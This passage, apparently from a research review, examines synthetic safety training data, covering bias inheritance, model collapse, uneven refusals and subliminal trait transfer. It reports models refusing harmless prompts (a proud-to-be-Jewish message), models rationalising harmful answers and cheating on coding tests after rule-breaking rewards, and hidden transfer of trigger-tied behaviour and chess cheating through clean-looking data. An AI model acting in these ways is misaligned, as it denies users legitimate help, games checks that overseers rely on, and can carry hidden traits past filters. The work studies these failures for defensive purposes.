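The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results, and the bars mean a list's length as a vector. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, which suggests that the student was reverting to its old behaviour.

This gives a way to choose among the eight answers without a judge, by picking the one with the lowest similarity. On average, the success rate of attacks fell by a relative 28% to 35% on three tests, so an attack that had worked half the time would work about a third of the time. After reinforcement learning, the reduction was smaller on one test (22%) but larger on the other two (35% and 48%). Choosing the answer the student was most confident in made the students less safe, presumably because they were often confident in answers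 that matched their earlier behavior.

Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of general ability minimal, but scores fell by 7.6% on maths and 11.4% on general knowledge. This makes sense, because when the original model already knows the right answer to a maths question, there is no reason to prefer the answer least like its own. Writing eight answers also takes about eight times as much computation as writing one. A developer could reduce both problems by limiting the method to requests that a classifier flags as risky.

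### Does it survive later training?

Safety training is often followed by more training on maths, coding or other tasks, so its effects have to last. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, and the versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others. But the researchers chose training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which would be expected to support the constitution.

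OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less favourable result. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well and another on the same number about AIs choosing to behave badly. It then trained both to reason, using maths, coding and question-answering tasks but no safety training. The model trained on good behaviour still did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic conversations, the two models were mostly similar. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained on no such documents.

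On one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make a model more sensitive to the issue. The documents were fictional scenarios about AIs in general and didn't explain a policy, so the result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. But it suggests that stories alone may not be enough if the rest of the training doesn't address safety.

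In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to other areas and held up under adversarial pressure.

The hardest case is later training that rewards breaking the rules. This can happen by accident, for example when a program gets full marks on a coding task by cheating on its tests. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a constitution to an open OpenAI model and then rewarded it for breaking the rules, in one experiment by answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems and in another by cheating on coding tasks. The constitution slowed the model in learning to answer the harmful requests, but it prevented neither behaviour.

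A version of the constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular and may have come from the extra training in general. Some good effects, such as less cheating on written tasks, did last outside the behaviour that the training rewarded.

Before giving a harmful answer, the models usually generated an argument that their rules didn't apply, so they hadn't forgotten the rules, either. In one case, the argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Explaining the values was supposed to prevent this kind of reinterpretation, but when Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions with and without reasons for the same rules, the reasons made little difference.

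Khursheed and colleagues' later training rewarded violations of the constitution. In the earlier studies, Anthropic's later training supported the constitution, and Li, Wichers and colleagues tested the effect of explanations without later training that opposed them. The opposing training can't fully explain the different results, because Khursheed and colleagues also saw little difference between their constitutions before it began.

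The kind of reason may matter more. In Anthropic's advice data, Claude explains what is at stake in a particular dilemma, such as a power cut during a heatwave. In Khursheed and colleagues' constitution with reasons, every other rule follows from loyalty to America. The model should avoid harm, for example, because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Khursheed and colleagues chose this constitution as a test case and don't recommend it. A model might well learn less from such a reason than from one about the people who could get hurt. They also used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

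### Predicting what else will change

Policy-derived training can also carry over too far and change behaviour that the policy wasn't written to address. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite an earlier finding that making models more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They measured such side effects systematically, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution.

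They trained separate copies of four models on individual values. For one version of the experiment, a model generated 5,000 prompts for each value and answers that followed it, much like the policy-grounded data in STAR-1. They then tested every trained copy on dilemmas in which two values conflict. If a is how often the original model sides with a value, and a′ is how often the trained model does, the effect of an increase is:

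Effect = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose training a model to be honest raises the share of dilemmas in which it sides with privacy from 60% to 80%. The effect is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the share rose by half of the 40 percentage points it could have risen. For a decrease, we divide the change by the starting share instead.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other. The correlation was only 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Comparing the models' internal activity while they applied the values predicted the effects better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. A developer who adds a rule about honesty therefore can't tell from the policy's wording which other behaviours will shift, and has to test for them after training.

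## Which biases does a trained model take over from its generator?

A student model can pick up unintended behaviour from the model that wrote its training examples. If the generator treats one group of people differently from another, its examples will too, and the student may learn to do the same. Researchers call this bias inheritance. Bias can enter safety data through the choice of prompts, the answers, mistakes in applying the policy, or the policy itself, and each source needs a different remedy.

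### How a bias gets into safety data

Prompts can leave out the dangers that some people face. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) reports a search of 12 English safety datasets, including BeaverTails, for 20 terms connected with harm in Bangladesh. Only one of the terms, "dowry", appears, and only in one dataset. "Yaba", the name of a methamphetamine pill common in Bangladesh, never appears in the 80,587 unique prompts, while "methamphetamine" appears 290 times. Methods that reuse existing prompts, such as STAR-1, can't fill these gaps.

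Prompts can also overrepresent one group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier findings that automatic detectors of harmful content disproportionately flag African American English. If developers used such a detector to select harmful prompts, too many of the selected prompts would be in that dialect. A student model might then learn to associate the dialect with refusing, just as it might with the word "kill".

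A generator can answer the same prompts differently for different groups of people. In tests reported in *VISTA* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen2-VL refused to answer questions about 50.8% of photos of Asian people, compared with 35.4% for Black people and 36.6% for White people. If a developer used this model to answer prompts like MSR-Align's "Describe everything about this person", the training data would pair Asian faces with refusals more often, although no rule calls for that. Four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so a different generator could largely avoid the problem.

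A generator can also misapply a fair policy. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that they love their people and are proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declines to respond because its answer might seem discriminatory. If a record like this got into a policy-grounded dataset, the student would learn to refuse harmless messages about Judaism and cite the rule against hate speech.

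Finally, the generator may follow the policy exactly and so reproduce the judgements of the people who wrote it. Safety specifications mostly reflect the English language, US law and Western institutions, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). For example, a privacy rule might protect US Social Security numbers but not mention the identity numbers that other countries use. A better generator would only apply this rule more consistently, and a judge that scored the records against the same policy would not mark them down for the omission.

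### The simplest model of a mixture

Suppose half of the human-written prompts that mention a certain religion are harmful, but a generator makes 70% of its prompts about that religion harmful. An equal mixture of the two gives 60%. If g is the share of generated data, the general formula is:

Harmful share = (1 − g) × 50% + g × 70%

With one generated prompt for every four human ones, g is 0.2 and the result is 54%.

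A student can behave in a more skewed way than its data. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how much. If we treat refusing as a single choice with probability p, the temperature changes that probability to:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At temperature T = 1, a 60% chance of refusing stays at 60%. At T = 0.5 it rises to 69%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%. A student that learned to refuse 60% of the time could therefore always refuse at a low enough temperature. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related effect, in which generators produce too much of what is already common in their training data, so a student can exaggerate its teacher's patterns.

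### Early warnings and measurements

Wang and colleagues warned that Self-Instruct's loop could amplify stereotypes, and they saw GPT-3's trouble producing balanced labels as a sign of its existing biases. They also expected the method to help most with tasks that were common in the generator's pretraining data, leaving the trained model weaker on rare ones. They didn't measure how much these problems carried over to the trained model.

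Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, measured how training on another model's answers changes a model's biases. They had two models, LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral, answer Alpaca's 52,000 prompts, which weren't designed to bring out any particular bias. They then trained three models on each set of answers. Overall scores for social bias changed by up to 36%. When LLaMA 2 13B was trained on LLaMA 2 7B's answers, its disability bias score rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six trained models, and by 40% in the worst case.

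Some students became less biased after learning from a more biased teacher. The rise in toxicity may not come from the teachers, since fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can undo some of a model's safety training. A developer therefore can't predict a student's biases just by measuring the teacher's.

Shimabucoro and colleagues also showed that developers can deliberately change a student by selecting which generated data it trains on. For each prompt, they collected several answers and kept the one that scored best on a chosen measure. Keeping the least toxic answers reduced the student's toxicity by up to 40%. Selecting for other measures made its answers up to 116% longer or their vocabulary up to 43% more varied. The method works only for traits that developers choose to measure. STAR-1's filter selected records in a similar way, but none of its three criteria covered whether the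 answers treated groups equally.

### Six kinds of bias and ten tasks

The most detailed study of the problem is Li, Chen and colleagues' *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of human-written data and data the model had generated. Generated data made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of each mixture. The human data were professional biographies in the gender experiments and survey answers from around the world in the culture experiments.

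They prompted the generator in six ways that might bring out different biases. These are examples for the biographies:

| What the prompt reveals | Example |
|---|---|
| One person, one trait | A female professor |
| One person, several traits | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture |
| One person, only a name | Someone called João |
| Two people, one trait each | The more outstanding of a man and a woman who are both dentists |
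| Two people, several traits each | The same choice, with ages and cultures added |
| Two people, only names | The same choice between María and Omar |

A seventh, neutral prompt asked for a biography of a professor and gave no other details.

The ten tasks produced quite different results:

| Task | Effect of adding generated data |
|---|---|
| Identifying a profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
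| Recommending a salary | Higher for both, but more so for men |
| Choosing whom to hire | More candidates with Spanish names, especially men; fewer with Arabic names |
| Detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgarity (four tasks) | Usually better with 10% or 20% generated data |
| Detecting social bias and abuse (two tasks) | Worse, and more so as the generated share grew |
| Writing stories | Fewer negative adjectives for Spanish characters; more for Arabic ones at shares of 20% and 50% |

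Li, Chen and colleagues show the sizes of most of these effects only in charts. Their statistical tests suggest that the differences aren't just chance. For example, the gap between men's and women's salaries has a p-value of 0.0047, so a gap this large would be rare if only chance were involved. But we can't tell from the p-value whether the gap is big enough to matter.

It's also hard to say which of these tasks is most like refusing harmful requests. Detecting hate speech, which improved, and detecting bias against particular groups, which got worse, seem equally close.

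How often each group appears in the data isn't enough to predict the result. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineering, but the student became worse at identifying women's professions. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated data strengthened associations from pretraining, but they didn't test this directly.

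The direction of the effect also depended on the model. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini with 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, and women's recommended salaries rose while men's fell. They think the model's earlier fairness training may have made it favour historically under-represented groups. Four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, shifted in men's favour, and the larger ones generally had wider salary gaps. A DeepSeek model similar in size to the largest Qwen3 model shifted in women's favour.

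### Three remedies with mixed results

Li, Chen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the bias. The first adds a warning to each generated example that the text may be biased. The second, masking, replaces words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". The third changes the training itself, by adding a penalty when generated examples differ too much from human ones:

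Penalty = (average representation of human examples − average representation of generated examples)²

A representation is the list of numbers the model computes for a text.

| Remedy | Where it helped most | Where it did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Identifying professions | Hiring, where only the 5% share improved, and modestly |
| Masking | Small generated shares, and biases tied to particular words | Most gender tasks, where it was weaker than the others |
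| Penalty | Salaries and hiring, especially at small shares | Some types of bias at a 50% share, and data whose questions match the human data |

None of the three mitigations worked in every case. The warning sometimes backfired, possibly by drawing the model's attention to the contrast between groups. Masking can remove context that the model needs. The penalty compares only averages, so it could miss a bias that leaves them unchanged.

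Safety data may be an especially difficult case. All three remedies did poorly on one set of cultural data where the human and generated examples had nearly the same questions and differed mainly in their answers. Policy-grounded datasets are often like this, since a generator writes new answers to existing prompts. Masking has a further problem, because a model can't learn to recognise a request for jokes that demean Muslims if the word "Muslims" is masked.

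Shimabucoro and colleagues' method of choosing among several answers might suit safety data better, because a developer could select for equal treatment. For example, the developer could copy each prompt, change only the group it mentions, and discard the answers if the generator refuses one version and helps with the other. This check wouldn't catch a bias that isn't visible in the answers.

### What repeated rounds do

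Students often become generators. A company may use one model to write training data for the next, and that model to write data for the one after. In the simple model above, the skew grows only if each generator exaggerates what it learned. This table continues the example, with human data that is always 50% harmful:

| Human data in each round | What each new generator does | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
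|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Repeats what it learned | 60% | 55% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Half | Adds 20 points | 60% | 65% | 67.5% | 70% |
| None | Repeats what it learned | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| None | Adds 20 points | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

If a fraction *g* of the data is generated and the generator adds *a* points each time, the harmful share of prompts about the religion settles at 50 + *a* × *g* / (1 − *g*), as long as the generator's own prompts don't reach 100% harmful. With half human data and 20 added points, that is 70%. With 20 added points and more than 60% generated data, the generator eventually writes only harmful prompts about the religion, and the share settles at 50 + 50 × *g*, or 85% if *g* is 0.7. Fresh human data can therefore limit a skew but not remove it, and only if the human data isn't skewed in the same direction.

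The results from Li, Chen and colleagues over several rounds look most like the second row. Each round used 3,600 human-written biographies and an equal amount of generated data. Even so, recommended salaries kept rising for men and falling for women. The student also became worse at identifying professions for both.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar experiment that used no complete human biographies after the start. A model with half a billion parameters received the first 30 tokens of each biography, wrote the rest, and trained on the result. They scored how unevenly it recognised men's and women's professions, with higher scores for bigger gaps. Over five rounds, the score rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55, so a developer who watched only perplexity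 would have thought that training was going well.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness grows before the usual signs of damage appear. That fits the first round, when the gap rose to 15.84 and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. But by the fifth round MMLU had fallen from 42.1% to 32.1%, where guessing gets 25%, so the damage was visible in that score too. The improvement in perplexity is also less meaningful than it looks, because they measured it on each round's own training data, and a model naturally assigns high probability to text it generated.

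The gap didn't always keep growing. When the model wrote whole biographies from three human examples, the gap rose to 18.82 in the second round but fell to 13.45 by the fifth. Restarting each round from the same early version of the model made the final gap smaller with the first way of writing biographies (17.92) but larger with the second (18.90).

### How rare cases disappear

A generator that adds no bias can still lose rare cases by chance. Suppose one safety prompt in 1,000 is about yaba and a generator writes 1,000 prompts at that rate. The chance that none of them mentions yaba is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, and the next generator learns what to write only from those prompts, it will have no examples of the topic. The student model may still have learned about yaba in pretraining, so it could answer dangerous questions about it that it was never trained to refuse.

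Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse, which happens when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. Rare cases disappear first, and after enough rounds the output has little variety left. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model over several rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model. Perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

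Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that developers can keep the old data. They trained small language models on a set of children's stories, had each model generate a new set, and trained the next model on either the new stories alone or the old and new stories together. Errors grew when they replaced the old stories but stayed level or fell when they kept everything. Generating more text each time they replaced the stories slowed the growth in errors but didn't prevent it.

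For a simple linear model, they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates. When new data replaces old data, each round adds about the same amount of error, so ten rounds give ten units. When the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total in round i, and it adds at most about 1/i² units:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten rounds, the total is about 1.55, and it never exceeds 1.64 however many rounds follow.

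Rare details can disappear even when average error is low. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried the same thing with pictures of faces, the accumulated data preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. In safety data, the rare details might be unusual scams or drugs known only in one country.

Researchers still disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse continued even when real data was mixed with generated data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists other factors, including how good the first model is and how the amount of data grows, and notes that biased selection can speed up collapse.

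Most of these safety data pipelines filter heavily, so the filter's preferences matter. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which a model that retrains on its own filtered outputs gradually comes to match the filter's preferences. If the filter is a judge that shares the generator's bias, more rounds of filtering will reinforce that bias.

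### Uneven refusals

None of these experiments on inheritance used safety data. The best evidence about safety comes from tests of finished models, which do refuse unevenly.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 hostile requests with a blank for the target and filled it with 41 different groups. In one example, a model refused to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Requests targeting Americans, Canadians and the French consistently had some of the lowest refusal rates. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender, but the other models refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women.

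Some people would defend extra caution about groups that face more abuse. A company that wants this should say so in its policy. Otherwise, a generator might apply a general rule against stereotypes mostly to well-known targets, and a model trained on its output would learn a narrower rule than the one its developers wrote.

This caution can also affect harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one large test, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Protection was weaker for disabled people. Airavata, a model designed for India, gave harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any combination of model and group, even though it refused 41% of the harmless prompts in another test.

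How people identify themselves can also matter. Haq and Saldías gave two models the same tasks with different introductions. Stating "I'm Black Male" made refusals more likely, while wording the instruction in African American English cut them to nearly zero. Answers to the dialect prompts were also more negative about sensitive topics. The researchers wrote the dialect with a model's help, including lines like "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so real speakers might get different results.

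Refusal rates for harmless prompts also vary by language. According to *IndicSafe* (2026), a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22% to 33% in most of the South Asian languages tested, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the fewest.

In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), several models answered a survey about abortion while playing the role of imaginary women. Only Llama 3.1 8B ever refused, replying that it couldn't promote or condone abortion, although it only had to choose from a list of options. It refused at least once for 75% of the women whose race was given as "Other" and for 8.1% of the White women. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) suggests that selective refusals on political questions may reflect the biases of a company or a culture.

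Any of these patterns could end up in a dataset if a model that has them were used to generate the data. But the studies don't show whether the patterns came from pretraining, human labels, generated data or all three. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns are more similar within a family of models than between families, which suggests that they come from training after pretraining, but not that generated data in particular is the cause.

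The comparison between SafeChain's two versions gives some indirect support, since the student became much more cautious after training on GPT-3.5's answers, but it didn't measure differences between groups. A direct test would collect answers to the same prompts from two generators with different refusal patterns, train the same student separately on each set, and compare its refusals group by group. The main experiments on STAR-1, MSR-Align and PolicyAlign don't include such a test, so the case for inherited group bias in safety data still rests mostly on results from tasks like hiring and salaries.

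### When a policy travels abroad

Translating a dataset doesn't remove its authors' assumptions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives examples of prompts that translate perfectly but may not make the same sense elsewhere. One is a request for a US politician's Social Security number, which means little in a country without such numbers. Self-Instruct's seed task about finding a person's "SSN number" would have the same problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes more generally that translated tests keep the harm categories of their English originals.

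Studies reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that meaning can also change in translation, causing a multilingual safety system to miss a harm that depends on local context. More translated data wouldn't help if the original policy had no category for that harm. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* similarly argues that an automated search for unsafe behaviour based on an English-centred list of harms will get better at finding those harms but won't reveal that the list is English-centred.

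The remedy is to start with local knowledge. XL-SafetyBench has 25 subcategories of harm for each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. ML-Bench uses regional regulations for 14 languages. UbuntuGuard, whose questions were written by 155 African experts, showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. All three are tests, but a developer could give the same rules to a generator to make training data. PolicyAlign's method should suit this well because it needs only a policy, provided that the generator knows enough about the place to write realistic prompts.

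### Are human annotators less biased?

People pass on biases too. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream White English, and often scored the African American Language texts lower. They suggest unrepresentative samples of annotators as a possible cause. A generator trained with such a reward model could carry the annotators' bias into data that no human has labelled.

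Annotators' judgements about safety also depend on where they come from. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) divides raters into four cultural groups and looks for items that only one group considers unsafe, which would be labelled safe without that group. The method counts any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, so some of these items may involve only mild concerns. BeaverTails, whose annotators had similar backgrounds, could easily contain such mistakes.

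The main advantage of human annotators is that they don't all make the same mistakes. If 70 annotators each lean 10 points in a random direction, their average is typically off by about 1.2 points (10 / √70). A single generator that leans 10 points does so throughout the dataset. The advantage shrinks if the annotators share a background, because their biases then point the same way.

Telling a generator to answer as people from different cultures may not produce the same variety. When Li, Chen and colleagues compared Llama's answers in such roles with real survey responses, the two differed noticeably, and more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Spanish and Portuguese. Invented annotators are therefore least reliable for the people whose views are most likely to be missing from the data.

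## Can a trait pass through data that looks clean?

Removing biased records helps only if the bias is visible in them. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

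In the experiment, a teacher model gets a system prompt saying that it loves owls. It then receives a few numbers and continues the list. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask this student model about its favourite animal.

According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the students chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training. The teachers and students were OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or simple maths reasoning.

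Not every preference passes from teacher to student. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts successes for only 7 of 18 animals in a set of the original results. Transfer also worked mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model, and a preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A Nature Asia press summary includes the researchers' caution that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits.

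The procedure is a form of context distillation. When developers distil a safety policy, they choose prompts that the policy covers. Here the prompts are unrelated to the instructions, but the student still learns from them.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Training the teacher to like owls changes many weights slightly, and some of those weights also affect how it continues a list of numbers. When the student is trained to copy those numbers, its weights move partly in the direction the teacher's moved.

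Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the number outputs. The teacher's outputs shift by Jd. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared gap, its own weights change by:

s = η JᵀJd, so s · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, and it points at least partly in the same direction if the teacher's training affected the numbers at all.

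Imagine a model with only two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its liking for owls is 2a + b, and its number output is a − b. Training gives the teacher a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so its liking for owls is 0.5 and its output is 0.1. The most direct way for the student to match that output is to set a = 0.05 and b = −0.05. This raises the student's liking for owls to 0.05, although it trained only on the number. In a different model, liking for owls might be a + 2b, and the same change would lower it to −0.05.

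The proof covers small steps and doesn't give the size of the effect. Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small image network with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, was trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It learned to recognise digits without seeing any in training.

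A system prompt doesn't change any weights, so the theory doesn't directly cover the owl experiment. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a link. They measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

v = average of (activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

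Adding the vector v to an unprompted model's activations made its number lists pass on the preference. Removing v from a prompted teacher's activations stopped nearly all of the transfer. Adding a fixed vector is much like changing a few weights, so the theory may well apply here too.

### Is it only a side effect of low-rank adapters?

Many researchers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, because it is cheaper than changing the whole model. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

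W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α controls the size of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so it can change the model in far fewer ways.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at different LoRA ranks. As the rank increased, the preference usually grew stronger and then weakened. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

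The trait's transfer also depended on the system prompt. These are the rates at which students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves, after training with Qwen's default prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

| Adapter rank | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
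| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

The rate without a system prompt hardly changed with rank, and it was about the same for students trained with the ChatGPT prompt. So 12.9% is probably close to an untrained Qwen's rate without a system prompt, and the students may have shown no acquired preference in that test. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. Switching off the adapter at that word alone removed most of the effect.

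They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. This makes accidental transfer less worrying, but developers often train and deploy a model with the same system prompt, so a tester who left the prompt out could miss a preference that customers would see.

### What later experiments found

Nief and colleagues used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Feng (2026) pointed out in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that low-rank adapters need a higher one. When Feng tuned the rate separately for each rank, the initial rise disappeared, and the lowest-rank adapters passed on the preference most strongly.

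*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) extended this work. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student named cats 87% of the time if it was trained with a rank-1 adapter, but only 3% of the time if it was fully fine-tuned. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Variety mattered more than the amount of training, since high-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 lists picked up the preference less strongly than those trained twice on 25,800 different lists.

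Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorise a small set of lists, while a constrained one has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them. A liking for cats appears to be such a change. In support of this, they found that with 10,000 lists and rank 128, a penalty that kept the adapter's weights small raised the share of answers naming cats from 0% to 78%.

These numbers come from favourable conditions, because Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would be more likely to choose the rate whose model best predicts unseen data. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs barely did at any rank.

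Calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" is too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters. The finding about system prompts has held up better, because Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing. But Tang and colleagues' models had no chat training, which suggests a shared system prompt isn't necessary in every model.

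It is also unclear whether Nief and colleagues' findings apply to the original GPT-4.1 results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service's method isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it used adapters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that the service is no longer available for the models in question. Nief and colleagues also didn't test the small image network or the theory, neither of which involves adapters.

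Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal results on Qwen, but a Mistral model showed almost no effect. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher that preferred him. The effect reversed for some animals, with students less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on lists from teachers that preferred those animals.

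### Does it happen with ordinary text?

Safety datasets contain sentences, which can hold more hidden signals than lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred a certain animal. The paraphrases kept the meaning of the original texts, but training on them raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal.

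Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a student model could pick up a trait more complex than a preference. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 Alpaca instructions, removed anything related to counting or spelling, and trained a student on the rest. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In other experiments, students partly acquired a behaviour tied to a trigger and a tendency to cheat at chess.

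Some data only looks clean. In a related set-up called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for something like Catholicism answers Alpaca instructions, and a judge told the target preference removes anything suspicious. Feng and colleagues searched one such dataset for words like "grace" and "reverence" and found them in about one record in 200. A second judge rejected about half of a sample of those records. When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered it with the second judge, students trained on the result named Catholicism about half as often in one test. Part of the preference had evidently passed through faint clues that a better filter could catch.

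A preference can also get in when nobody generates any text. Logit-linear selection takes existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and scores each pair by how much a trait prompt would strengthen a model's preference for the first answer:

Score = preference with the trait prompt − preference without it

Here "preference" means the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the trait, although the pairs seem unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this works even when the student is a different model. A biased judge that picks a small fraction of a large dataset might have a similar effect, though these experiments selected for the trait on purpose.

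### What this could mean for STAR-1 and PolicyAlign

None of these experiments used STAR-1 or PolicyAlign, so what follows is inference.

STAR-1's generator, DeepSeek-R1, has a different base model from its students, which should weaken any hidden signal. Tang and colleagues measured how much that helps with number lists. They counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and recorded how far those students' probability of naming the animal had risen:

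| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
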